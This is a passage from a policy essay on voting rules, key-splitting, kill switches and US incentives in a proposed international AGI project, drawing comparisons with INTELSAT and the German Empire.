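INTELSAT's permanent rules combined a cap on the largest member's votes with a minimum number of members. A small example separates the two effects. Suppose a leader has 45 votes, five others have 11 each, and a decision needs 51. The five others can vote yes or no in 32 combinations, and the leader's vote decides the outcome in 30 of them. The exceptions are when all five vote yes and when all five vote no. On the Banzhaf index, used earlier for the Bundesrat, the leader has 75% of the voting power.

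| Rule | Leader's vote decides | Leader's voting power | Allies it needs to win | Members needed to pass a decision without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 of 100 votes | 94% | 75% | 1 | 5 |
| 51 votes and four of the six members | 47% | 30% | 3 | 5 |
| Leader capped at 30 votes, others raised to 14 each | 63% | 33% | 2 | 4 |

The double majority and the cap reduce the leader's voting power by about the same amount, but they protect against different dangers. Under the double majority, the leader needs three allies to pass anything but only one to block any decision. This rule is better if the main worry is that the leader will release a dangerous model over the others' objections. Under the cap, four members can act without the leader, which matters more if they may one day want to shut something down and the leader doesn't.

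The double majority also protects better against separate deals. If one member always votes with the leader, the pair has 56 votes under the first rule and needs no other member. The pair needs one more member under the cap and two more under the double majority.

In Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The United States might be able to meet the vote requirement alone, because companies' shares carry no votes and the project would sell the last 23% of its shares in stages. If companies held all of that 23%, or nobody had bought it yet, only the other 77% of shares would carry votes. The US's 52% of shares would then carry 67.5% of the votes, just over two-thirds, unless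 the treaty fixed the US share of the votes at 52%.

The founders' consent would then be the only check. It would reduce the United States' voting power on major decisions from 100% to about 25%, because the United States would need the support of five of the other eight founders, though it could still block any of these decisions. The draft treaty at the end of Forethought's proposal includes the two-thirds vote but omits the founders' consent, presumably by oversight. Allied negotiators would want to catch this.

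### Rockets and managers

Prussia's power came more from its army and its hold on the imperial offices than from its votes. INTELSAT's largest member had weaker forms of both advantages.

COMSAT held the American votes and also managed the system. It prepared the budgets, recommended which satellites to build, chose the contractors and collected the members' payments. The committee of members had to approve contracts above $500,000, but contracts COMSAT had signed before the treaty, including the one for the first satellite, remained in force. Other members could nominate technicians to help assess designs, but the committee could select them only with COMSAT's agreement. COMSAT gave up management in 1979, after a transition under the permanent treaty.

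The members also owned the satellites jointly, but only the United States could launch them, and the 1964 agreement excluded rocket technology from what members shared. France and West Germany needed American rockets for their two Symphonie satellites, which the United States launched in 1974 and 1975 on condition that they didn't compete commercially with INTELSAT. No vote in the consortium could have changed that. European governments had meanwhile decided to build their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

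A joint AI project would probably depend on its largest member even more. Forethought suggests hiring Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to do the work, and all three are American or American-owned. The US government has already barred foreign employees of one of them from that company's newest models, and it could do the same to foreign staff in a joint data centre.

The largest member could also act outside the project. Suppose the project holds a fifth of the world's AI compute, half of it in the United States, and the other four-fifths are divided as now, with 72% in the United States. If the US government took over all the chips on its territory, it would have about 68% of the world's compute. Placing half of the project's chips abroad would have lowered the US share by only about four points from today's 72%.

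How much this matters depends on what AGI could do. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* speculates that the first project to go well beyond human ability might quickly automate almost the whole economy, build an army or disarm every other power. The project could then choose whether to share control. If this is even roughly right, the other members couldn't enforce a vote taken after that point, so they would need physical safeguards in place beforehand.

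### Keys in several capitals

One option is to make the system unusable without the cooperation of other members. Forethought proposes encrypting the model weights and giving each founder part of the key, so that at least six of the nine would have to combine their parts to decrypt the weights. Cryptographers have known how to split a key like this since 1979. In the simplest version, which needs two holders, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets one point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the key. One holder alone can draw many lines through a single point, and they cross the axis at different heights, so every key remains possible. A more complicated curve does the same for six holders out of nine.

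Such a split would protect a stored model well. But a model has to be decrypted to run, so once the founders had approved its use, there would be working copies in American data centres. Some chips have secure enclaves, sealed areas meant to hide data even from the machine's owner, but Belfield notes that these are less common on the most advanced AI chips. They may well fail to keep out a government with its own engineers and unlimited physical access.

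Forethought would also give the leaders of every founding country access to "kill switches" in the data centres. If a switch works by sending a signal to stop, American soldiers could disable it by cutting the cable. Belfield describes a better mechanism, remote enforcement, in which a chip works only while it keeps receiving signed approval from someone else, so cutting the cable would stop the chip. He proposes this mainly against smugglers, but the founders could use it on one another, provided the other countries could check that the chips' American designers hadn't left a way around it.

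In the stamp duty dispute of 1880, the smaller German states needed the chancellor to act. With permission-based chips, the other members could restrain the leader just by doing nothing. The leader would have to persuade or threaten them into signing.

Letting any single founder stop the machines would risk wrongful shutdowns. If each of nine founders had an independent 2% chance of stopping them by mistake or under foreign pressure in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown that year would be about 17%. Requiring three founders to act together would make wrongful shutdowns rarer, but the leader could then block a shutdown by winning over enough of the others.

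Even if members divided the keys to the model's weights, a leader that left the project could rehire the engineers and use what they know to train a new model on its own chips. Developers of open-weight models stay close behind the best closed models without access to those models' weights, so divided custody might delay a determined leader by only months. The delay would be longer if the project was far ahead of everyone else, as Forethought intends, since the project would pay for training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt.

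### Would the leader agree?

The United States has only a weak financial reason to join. If it would make a net profit of 100 alone, a 52% share of a joint profit would be better only if the joint profit exceeded 192. Sharing costs might strengthen that reason if a single training run costs $1 trillion by the end of the decade, as Forethought projects. But America's largest technology companies are spending about three-quarters of that this year without help from foreign governments.

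The need for chips is a stronger reason. The Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and German founders could offer the project priority access to their equipment, or threaten to withhold it. Forethought leaves Taiwan off its list of founders because this might make China more willing to join, but Taiwan could hurt the United States soonest, so its absence weakens the coalition considerably. Belfield also thinks the allies could build a rival project with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and French or Scandinavian electricity, but he considers this clearly second-best. He doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan could do without American protection against China.

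Forethought argues that the threats needn't be very credible, since the United States would still control most of what happens. The voting terms do leave it a majority and a permanent veto, which makes the plan acceptable to Washington but restrains it little. The argument is much weaker for the split weights and kill switches, which would take away its ability to act alone. Washington would have most reason to refuse those.

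Expecting AGI soon could make the United States more or less willing to join a joint project. Forethought thinks American leaders would be more likely to join if they foresaw an explosive acceleration in AI, because other countries would then have much more to lose and might threaten sabotage or even war. But an American president who expected the first AGI to be decisive would have much more to gain by keeping sole control of it. Americans outside the government may be more supportive, since they might want some of the keys to be out of their president's reach.

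Timing would also be less favourable than it was for INTELSAT. In 1964 the Europeans expected the American lead to shrink, so they could accept poor terms and wait for better ones. Forethought's draft treaty follows the same approach, calling for a permanent agreement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. But the American lead in AI may well grow, and five years after AGI could be too late to bargain. The other states would need their keys and data centres before the first large training run, while the United States still depends on their chips.
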